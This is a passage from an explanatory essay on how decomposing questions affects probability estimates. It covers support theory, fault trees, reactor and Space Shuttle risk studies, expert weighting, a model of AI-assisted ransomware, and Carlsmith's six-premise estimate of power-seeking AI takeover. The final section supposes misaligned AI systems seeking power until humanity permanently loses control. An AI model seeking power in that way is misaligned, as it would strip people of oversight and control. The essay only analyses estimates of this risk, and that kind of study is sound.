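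She could use the method properly by choosing an event that affects the risk without being necessary for it, such as the leading governments agreeing on strict limits to AI development, and judging the chance of catastrophe with and without it. Her estimate would then be an average of the two judgments rather than a product. Pulling her answer away from 0 and 100% would help if she tends to be too extreme, as people often are about general knowledge, but it would make her answer less accurate if the true probability is very small.

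### The car that will not start

All of these experiments gave people a complete set of parts, but a list of ways something could go wrong can leave some out. The standard engineering diagram for such a list is a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes, then into the causes of those.

In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew several versions of a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with between four and eight main branches, and asked people to judge how often each branch was to blame. Some versions left out whole branches. If people who see the full tree blame the fuel system for 20% of failures, the ignition for 15%, and "all other problems" for 10%, then people who see a tree without the fuel and ignition branches should put 45% under "all other problems", which now includes those causes. But *Fault trees* reports that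 people were quite insensitive to what was missing and spread most of the missing share over the branches they were shown.

Adding more detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only a small effect on people's judgments. But people judged the same set of faults to be more important when the researchers presented it as two branches instead of one.

Most people know quite a lot about why cars won't start, because they have had flat batteries and empty tanks. A garage could also use its repair records to show them which causes they had missed. If they still failed to notice that a list left out major causes, people judging an unfamiliar danger are likely to overlook more. A forecaster who works from somebody else's list of routes to an AI catastrophe will probably not notice which routes it leaves out, and an "other" category won't make up for them. The same applies to a list of reasons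 why things might turn out well.

### Unpacking and grouping

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description gathers a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of one possibility rather than another is its share of the total support:

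judged probability = support for it / (support for it + support for the alternative)

Suppose a traveller wonders whether tomorrow's flight will be late. In her mind, "late" has a support of 2 and "on time" a support of 8, so she puts the chance of a delay at 2/10, or 20%. Someone then asks her for the chance that the flight is late because of bad weather, a technical fault or a missing crew member. Naming each cause makes it more vivid, and each gets a support of 1. The support for "late" is now 3, so her answer rises to 3/11, or 27%, although she has learned nothing new about the flight. If the person had instead listed reasons for an on-time departure, such as a clear forecast and a new aircraft, the support for "on time" might have risen from 8 to 10, and her answer would have dropped to 2/12, or 17%, again without any new information.

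The experiments reported in *Support Theory* agree with the main prediction, that unpacking a possibility into its parts raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it. When there are more than two possibilities, the probabilities people give to the parts add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. The effect is stronger when the evidence fits many of the possibilities at once, and weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. The traveller might therefore reduce the effect by asking how many of the last hundred flights on her route were late, but this method is hard to use for an event that can happen only once.

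Unpacking an event into parts usually raises its judged probability, but not always. Tversky and Koehler's theory predicts that the judged probabilities of two exhaustive alternatives, such as "late" and "on time", always add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below what the theory allows, and extended it to cover them. So nobody can correct for the effect of unpacking by a fixed amount.

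Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, describe a bias towards the ignorance prior, which gives every listed possibility the same probability. People's answers lean towards this prior without fully matching it, so the result depends on how the analyst has grouped the possibilities.

Suppose an expert's evidence points to a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, but her answers lean one-fifth of the way towards an even split across the boxes on a form. If the boxes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she will answer 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. If catastrophe is divided into misuse, accident and takeover, three of the four boxes are catastrophes and her answers for them will total 23%. If there is one box for catastrophe and three for different kinds of good future, she will answer 13%. Decision analysts usually draw up the boxes before the experts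 arrive, and an expert who sees only one version cannot tell how much it changed her answer.

### Alternative routes and required steps

Listing more alternative routes to an outcome tends to raise a forecaster's estimate, as it did the traveller's, because each new route adds support for the same conclusion. By contrast, when she thinks hard about a required step, she usually thinks of ways it could fail. This unpacks the possibility of failure, so her estimate that the step will succeed tends to fall.

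Under support theory, listing reasons for or against each step could substantially change the estimate for a long chain. Suppose that, for one forecaster, each of six steps has a support of 8 and its failure a support of 2, so she gives each step 80% and the product is 26%. If she then lists the obstacles to each step, and the support for failure rises to 3, each step falls to 73% and the product to 15%. If she instead lists reasons why each step would succeed, and its support rises from 8 to 10, the product is 33%, more than twice as high.

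Researchers have shown many times that unpacking an event raises the probability people give it. The evidence that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes an estimate too low is weaker. The same theory predicts this effect, but Wright's participants showed no sign that multiplying made their forecasts worse, though their compound forecasts were short. Splitting can also produce overestimates when the parts are quantities, as in Henrion's experiment. A low product from a long chain is therefore a reason to check how the forecaster arrived at each number, but it doesn't prove that she has underestimated.

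A change in the estimate isn't always a mistake, either. The people judging the car had forgotten whole systems, and a longer list would have reminded them. Similarly, a forecaster whose estimate rises after she considers a route she had never thought of may have corrected an oversight. But if she only split a route she already had in mind into two, the rise comes from how she divided the routes. Someone who sees only her estimates can't tell which happened.

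*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends splitting the same problem in several ways and then settling on a single estimate. When MacGregor and Sarah Lichtenstein tried this in 1991, people mostly settled on a figure between the two estimates, as if averaging them. Suppose a forecaster gets 4% from a chain of steps, 15% from her overall impression and 20% from a list of alternative routes. The average is 13%. Averaging helps if the chain's figure is too low and the list's is too high, but not if she drew up both from the same reading and left the same gaps in each.

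## Risk models of reactors, the Space Shuttle and AI misuse

In most of those experiments, researchers could look up the right answer. Engineers split questions in the same way to estimate the chance of rare disasters, but they may wait decades to learn the answer. They usually have failure records for valves, pumps and rocket motors, even if the whole reactor or spacecraft has never failed, which gives them an advantage over anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Reactors and Space Shuttles later had accidents, so some of the estimates can be compared with what happened.

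### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment computes the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that lead to it. Analysts draw event trees, which start with something going wrong and trace what could happen next. They also draw fault trees, like the one for the car that would not start, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. In a fault tree, causes are joined by "and" gates, where every cause has to occur, or "or" gates, where one is enough.

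Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply once every ten years on average. It then needs at least one of two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps. In 1,000 tests, each generator failed to start 20 times, or 2% of the time. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the reactor's core, but that pump fails 5% of the time. If the two generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The event tree then has three branches:

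| After the plant loses outside power | Outcome | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | Safe | 0.09996 |
| Both generators fail, the steam pump works | Safe | 0.000038 |
| Both generators fail, the steam pump fails | Core damage | 0.000002 |

The engineers estimated the plant's chance of core damage at 1 in 500,000 per year. At that rate, the plant would have one such accident every 500,000 years on average, but they got the figure from a few years of tests.

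If one generator failure in ten comes from something that disables both machines, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, both fail about 0.23% of the time, and the chance of core damage rises almost sixfold, to about 1 in 86,000 per year. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Testing the generators one at a time would never reveal what share of failures they make up, so the analyst has to estimate that share in some other way. Here the estimated chance of core damage depends more on that share than on the thousand tests.

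### The Reactor Safety Study

A 1957 government study put an upper limit on the harm a large reactor accident could do, but people didn't think then that anyone could estimate its probability. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and combine them into an overall risk. Stephen Hanauer, the commission's technical adviser, was persuaded but troubled, and wondered whether they dared to do it.

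The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

After a long controversy, the commission asked a group that included earlier critics and defenders of the study to review it. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But the group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and thought its error ranges were "greatly understated".

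One of their examples concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when operators push them into the core. The analysts needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. The chance for a single rod was about 1 in 10,000, so if the rods fail independently, the chance for three is 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single-rod failures involve all three, it is 1 in a million. The analysts treated these two numbers as limits and took their geometric mean, which is 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times as high. Bates's survey of AI risk had a similar gap between the two kinds of average, and the engineers had no better basis for choosing between them.

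In another case, a single recorded failure was enough to check a calculation. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany showed that the whole emergency shutdown system did not work, the one such failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) If operators test the system monthly, such a fault lasts about two weeks on average before they find it. The system would then fail about 6 of every 100,000 times the reactor needed it, which is four or five times the study's estimate.

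Where the analysts had no failure records for a step, they used engineers' judgments. Lewis and colleagues defended this by comparing it to horse racing, where the opinions of handicappers and bettors set final odds that match the results remarkably well over the long run. Engineers who know a type of equipment can likewise give useful probabilities for its failure, though experience doesn't guarantee that they will be right. The reviewers also pointed out that nobody had estimated the probability of the core melt itself directly from judgment. They wanted extra caution about events that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of the steel vessel around the core. Most steps in an AI takeover estimate are also events that nobody has seen happen.

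The reviewers accepted that no list of accident sequences can be complete. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the study's total, and some members thought missing sequences would add little. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that a core melt, in a system as complex as a reactor, was much less likely than experience alone implied.

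By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record alone gave very little information about the rate of core melts. The table shows how likely the record would be at different true rates.

| True chance of a core melt per reactor-year | Chance of no melt in 300 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 93% |
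| 1 in 20,000 | 98.5% |

The clean record is evidence against a rate of 1 in 100, but it hardly helps to decide between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000. All the evidence for a rate as low as 1 in 20,000 came from the fault trees.

The study was more useful for comparing accidents than for its estimate of the total risk. In one of the two reactors it examined, the most likely route to a core melt involved a faulty arrangement of check valves, and by 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors. The study also found that small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human error contributed a lot to the risk. The reviewers complained that the commission's research and regulation didn't reflect this. They recommended that regulators use the method to set priorities, but avoid using it to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data.

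### Reactor accidents after the study

Six months after the review, in March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began with an interruption to the water that cools the reactor's steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open, which amounted to a small leak, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident therefore combined the three contributors that the study had ranked as important and the reviewers thought regulators were neglecting.

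This is good evidence that the study identified the right kinds of accident, but weaker evidence about its estimate of the overall melt rate. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in 659 reactor-years is about 3%. At 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of its range, the chance is about 15%. One accident can't show that the central estimate was wrong, but it makes the pessimistic end more credible.

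The industry had argued that the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American utilities. It concluded that the study's average figure was most likely 12 times too high, and at most four times too low. If the risk was 12 times lower, there was less than a 1% chance of any melt by 1979. The same comparison judged the study's error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13. But *WASH-1400*, a 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an institute report for the view that the ranges were not necessarily "greatly understated".

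In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. By then the world's light-water reactors, the type the study covered, had run for roughly 10,000 reactor-years and had four meltdowns. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number in that time is 0.5. If the four meltdowns were independent, the chance of so many would be about 0.2%. But one tsunami caused three of them, so it is fairer to count two accidents, and the chance of two or more is about 9%. At the study's pessimistic figure of 1 in 4,000, the expected number is 2.5.

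So the study's central figure was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole, by anywhere from a small margin to a factor of about ten. This test is rough because the analysts examined only two American reactors in detail and then extended the results to a hundred. Other plants differed in important ways. For example, many lacked an automatic pump shut-off that cut the calculated chance of one type of melt tenfold. Designs and training also changed after Three Mile Island, so no single rate applies to the whole period.

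The accidents also show where fault trees tend to be weak. Fires and earthquakes, like the tsunami, can disable several safety systems at once, and the reviewers in 1978 did not accept the study's conclusion that these hazards added almost nothing to the risk. The reviewers also cited a large fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where the staff improvised ways to keep the reactor cool. The study gave no credit for such improvisation, which made its estimates too high, but its poor treatment of failures with a common cause probably made them too low. The reviewers couldn't say which error was larger.

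Reactor risk studies have also handled human mistakes poorly. Early studies mostly covered operators failing to do something necessary, and hardly covered operators cutting back equipment that was working, as they did at Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that later studies of individual plants assumed workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

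### Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

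The best evidence for the engineers' view was the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable rate if the early flights of new designs were left out. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

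Estimates for the three main engines, which burned liquid fuel, were no closer together:

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to allow for at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so the risk is at least 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before adding the known problems that engineers hadn't solved.

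Feynman's figures depended on records for the parts, and he explained why the engine had fewer records than it should have had. Engineers usually test materials first, then components, then the whole machine, and learn how each part fails. NASA had designed the Shuttle's engine and put it together all at once, with little earlier study of its components. When a turbine blade cracked, it was hard to tell why or to predict when the next one would crack.

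Feynman also criticised the use of past successes as proof of safety, which he compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the solid rockets on several flights before Challenger. The designers had not expected any erosion, so it was a sign that nobody fully understood the seals. On one flight, the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a safety factor of three.

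Later formal assessments put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 per flight, near the engineers' original estimate. In 135 flights before the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA lost Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of 1 in 68. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million, so the record refutes it. But two losses are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 200. If the risk was the same on every flight, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

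The risk varied between flights because NASA fixed problems as it found them. Its analysts later estimated that the earliest flights carried a risk of about 1 in 10. The first 24 flights all returned safely. If each had carried a 10% risk, the chance of that was about 8%, so the crews would have been lucky, but not implausibly so. The analysts could make the 1 in 10 estimate only because they knew, decades later, which faults the early Shuttles had.

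Columbia was lost because a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing, which failed on re-entry. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it, just as it had grown used to the eroded seals. Feynman had examined the main engines and the electronics to see whether the faults of the solid rockets were part of a wider pattern, and noted that nobody had similarly studied the tank or the orbiter, the part with the wings.

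The Shuttle engineers based their risk estimate of 1 in 100 on long experience of the machine, not on multiplying a long chain of probabilities. A count of earlier rockets gave a similar answer, but the managers were unwilling to use either. The case does show that careful numbers can expose an unrealistic estimate, but it is weaker evidence for formal risk models than people often suggest.

### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

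Reactor and Shuttle analysts had to rely on expert judgment for many of the parts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safety, developed the classical model, a way of testing such experts. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one, the expert gives a range and the probability that it contains the true value.

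The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how easily chance could explain the mismatch between the expert's ranges and the true answers, so a score near zero means the expert is almost certainly miscalibrated. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

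Suppose Dora scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1.5 for informativeness, Emil scores 0.6 and 1.0, and Fay scores 0.0001 and 3.0. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.6 for both Dora and Emil, so each gets half the weight. Fay's accuracy is below the cut-off, so her answers don't count, although her narrow ranges made her sound the most certain.

Cooke's method has a good record. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the level at which statisticians usually reject a hypothesis. Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than both equal weights and averaging the experts' ranges in 26 of the studies. It also did better than equal weights when researchers set the weights using some of the questions with known answers and tested them on the rest. People who practise the method produced nearly all of this evidence.

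An early study by Cooke and two colleagues found that experts' answers to almanac questions didn't predict how well they would do in their own field. A forecaster's general knowledge is therefore a poor test of her AI estimates. She could answer questions about next year's AI systems and check her answers later. But Kahneman and Klein warned that skill at one task may not carry over to a similar one, and nobody has yet collected questions with known answers about anything like an AI takeover.

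### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

Several groups have begun to apply risk assessment to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes ways to list hazards, trace causes forward and backward as in event and fault trees, and record the reasons for each judgment, and it includes a workbook for assessors. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tests a smaller part of the process. It sets out a six-part scenario in which criminals attack large companies, and experts estimate the probability of success at one step, given an AI system's performance on a standard test.

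The fullest attempt so far concerns cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and six of their co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation. Each model has the same form:

expected loss per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

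One model deals with criminal gangs of about ten people who use ransomware against firms with revenues of $10–50 million. The gang breaks in through a weakness in internet-facing software, moves to other machines, copies data out, encrypts the firm's files and demands money. The model divides the attack into 11 steps, and the attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimated the probability of each step, assuming the step before it had succeeded.

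The analysts first estimated the loss without any help from AI. The table shows where the inputs came from.

| Input | Central figure | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1–40 | Counts of known criminals, narrowed by survey figures and guesses |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 | Victim counts, a guess at workload and a guess about morale |
| Chance of success | About 10% | – | Incident reports and expert review |
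| Effect of AI on each input | – | – | Experts' judgments, guided by AI test results |

The number of gangs is based only partly on data. The analysts started from an estimate of about 700 "affiliates", people or groups who rent ransomware from its makers. They judged that about 80 of these had the right level of skill and targeted firms of this size. They then counted only the 40% who both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those who break in through a software weakness, which left about nine, rounded to ten. The 29% comes from a survey of incidents, but the sources for the 40% varied widely. In one, 30% of attacks that encrypted files also involved stolen data, and in another, 96% of ransomware cases did. Using 96% would more than double the number of gangs.

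Murray and colleagues had records of successful attacks but hardly any of failed ones, which neither criminals nor victims tend to report, so they estimated the number of attempts in three ways. The first estimate, based on the hours of work in an attack, was 150 a year. For the second, they estimated from the records that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year. If 10% of attempts succeed, that means about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for a gang of ten. For the third, they guessed that a gang needs one ransom a month to stay motivated, which takes 400 attempts a year if 10% succeed and 30% of those victims pay. They settled on 200.

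The estimate of 350 attempts depends on the same 10% chance of success that the model later multiplies it by. If the true chance were 5%, the gang would need 700 attempts to produce the recorded attacks, but the model would still give 35 successful attacks. So the records support the figure for successful attacks, but its division into attempts and chance of success is mostly judgment. The figure of 35 may also be too high. The analysts divided the number of victims of LockBit, a ransomware operation, by its 190 affiliates and got about three a year for each. If many of those affiliates were gangs, applying that figure to each gang member would make the gang's total up to ten times too high.

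With its central figures, the model gives 10 × 200 × 0.1, or 200 successful attacks a year. This is at least plausible, since other sources report 600 to 800 claimed ransomware attacks a month worldwide, and the model covers a narrow slice of them. But multiplying the low ends of the ranges for the first two inputs alone gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000. That range is probably too wide, because of the compounded conservatism that Bogen described.

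### Adding the effect of AI

There are no outcome data on how AI changes this baseline. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two test sets. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software weaknesses that companies had paid people to report. For each task, the analysts asked experts to re-estimate every input, supposing that criminals had an AI system able to do that task and all the easier ones.

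Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to give about 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence. The group then discussed the answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. Murray and colleagues simulated the results thousands of times, taking all the inputs in each run from a single expert. This preserves any expert's tendency to give high or low answers throughout, which Bates's method of mixing the respondents removed. They gave every expert an equal chance of selection instead of using Cooke's weights.

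They did test whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. For individual experts, the correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. But this test only compares the experts with each other, and all nine could be far from the truth.

Small changes in the chance of success at each step compound here too. If the 11 steps of an attack are equally likely to succeed and the overall chance of success is 10%, each step has about an 81% chance. If AI raises that to 85%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. If AI also increases the number of gangs by half, there are about two and a half times as many successful attacks. An expert can't easily tell 81% from 85%, and no controlled trials have tested which is right.

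The process takes so much expert time that nine people covered only the ransomware model just described. For the other eight models, the analysts used the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were as much as 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' expected increase in total loss was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts. Both groups used the same model structure, baseline and test tasks, and no record of past attacks shows which group's estimates were more accurate.

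Each model produces a distribution of possible annual losses in dollars, usually given as a multiple of the loss without AI. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss, with the largest rise in phishing by amateurs. The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues say it fell because the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes get in the attackers' way, and because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. A long tail of very large losses raises the baseline's average, so cutting off the tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes. Part of the fall therefore comes from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty.

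The tail matters in the human estimates too. For the ransomware model, the average loss was above the top of the middle half of the simulated losses, so a minority of very high results accounts for much of the average. The average is therefore a poor guide to the typical result, but the middle half alone leaves out much of the expected loss.

Murray and colleagues say their results are not "a forecast or a prediction of real risk levels" and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are useful for comparing risks and for finding out where experts disagree. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study recommended similar uses in 1978. Murray and colleagues also list what they left out, including any response by defenders and the safeguards that AI companies put on their systems. Investigators could test parts of the models by comparing teams of attackers with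 and without AI help on practice networks. They could also watch whether recorded ransomware attacks rise as AI systems improve, although better defences or police action could hide the effect.

The method works less well for attacks that don't yet happen. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attackers and attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero, so an expert would have to estimate the absolute numbers without a starting point. For a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, they say, analysts would need a different approach.

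## Estimates of AI takeover built from six premises

Murray's experts could adjust the past rate of ransomware attacks, but AI takeover has no past rate to adjust. Anyone who splits the question into steps has to state the probability of each one outright. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this with six premises about the years up to 2070. Other people have since assigned their own probabilities to the premises, and two projects have turned the chain of premises into a simulation. Nobody can check the results against an outcome. But many of the people who judged the steps also answered the whole question directly, so readers can see how much the two methods' estimates differ.

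### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware". He calls such a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways nobody intended because something is wrong with its objectives.

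Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
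| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. He bases this on the philosopher Toby Ord's definition.

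Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. His doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems might do the work that seems to require planning. He finds the alignment premise the hardest to judge. Full alignment is difficult because developers using current machine-learning methods select systems by how they behave in training and don't directly control the systems' objectives. But fifty years is a long time to improve the methods, testing should expose many faults, and companies have reasons not to release a system they distrust. He also expects smaller failures to give warning before anything does a trillion dollars of damage. A trillion dollars is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so he thinks it far from certain that systems that did that much damage would go on to take power from everyone.

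These are good reasons for avoiding numbers near 0 or 100%, but they don't explain why Carlsmith chose 40% for the alignment premise instead of 25% or 55%, and he doesn't claim that they do. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and offers them because a phrase like "significant risk" would tell people less about his view and be harder to disagree with.

Multiplying Carlsmith's low-end estimates for the premises gives about 1%, and multiplying his high-end estimates gives about 40%. He reports that even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. Splitting the question into six premises did not remove this noise from his judgment.

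If his numbers are right, the 5% is also a lower bound on the risk he has in mind, because AI could take power before 2070 without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives to build one. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he calls this "especially unprincipled". He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems that do what they are told.

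Two of his doubts apply to the whole argument. He thinks visions of the future this specific generally turn out wrong, and he knows that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI. He tried "hazily" to allow for both. A chain of premises has no step for general doubts, so a forecaster has to include them by lowering the probabilities of some premises. Readers then can't tell how much of each number reflects doubt about the premise itself rather than doubt about this kind of argument.

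In May 2022, about a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Bates could not find any published changes to the separate premises that would explain the increase. Modest increases in five of them would bring the product to about 10%, for example raising the first premise to 74%, incentives to 91%, alignment difficulty to 46%, large-scale damage to 74% and loss of power to 46%. Doubling loss of power alone, from 40% to 80%, would have a similar effect. Readers can therefore compare their own estimates with his 2021 premises, but they can't tell what changed his mind a year later.

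### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, contracted the forecasting company Good Judgment for $231,000 to have superforecasters review his report and make their own predictions. Each forecaster first answered alone, using a survey much like the one earlier reviewers had filled in. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their answers. After a final round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

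| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
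| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They were far more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. The premise about humanity losing power accounts for a factor of eight in that fiftyfold difference. The overall estimates, 5% for him and 1% for them, don't show that their main disagreement was about whether people could contain the damage, rather than about whether AI would become powerful or be hard to align.

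This is the clearest benefit of splitting the question, and it doesn't depend on anyone's numbers being accurate. Splitting the question also reveals a premise that no event could settle. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, because the answer depends on how good a future the AI systems would create. If the superforecasters had accepted his estimate of 95%, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

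They gave three figures that could all pass for their estimate of the risk, and the wording of the questions explains much of the difference:

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Product of the group's median answers to the six premises |
| 1% | Their median answer when asked for the chance that all six are true by 2070 |
| 6% | Their median chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 |

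The 0.2% and the 1% are both estimates for the same event. The gap may come from multiplying medians, as with Ana, Ben and Cleo, or from forecasters whose overall estimates didn't match their estimates for the individual steps.

The 6% estimate is for a broader question. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, already exists. It also allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and doesn't require Carlsmith's six premises. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe by 2200, and the longer period could explain why this is higher than 1%. But the same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. These answers don't contradict each other, because the two terms have different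 definitions, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions were different enough to justify the gap.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. Few of the written reviews persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where they have less of a record. He had also expected thoughtful outsiders to give lower numbers than he did. He still treated the superforecasters' answers as evidence, since he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him. Their success with other questions might favour their 1% over his 5%, but it can't show whether the 1% they gave directly is nearer the truth than the 0.2% implied by their answers on the separate premises.

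### The multiple-stage fallacy

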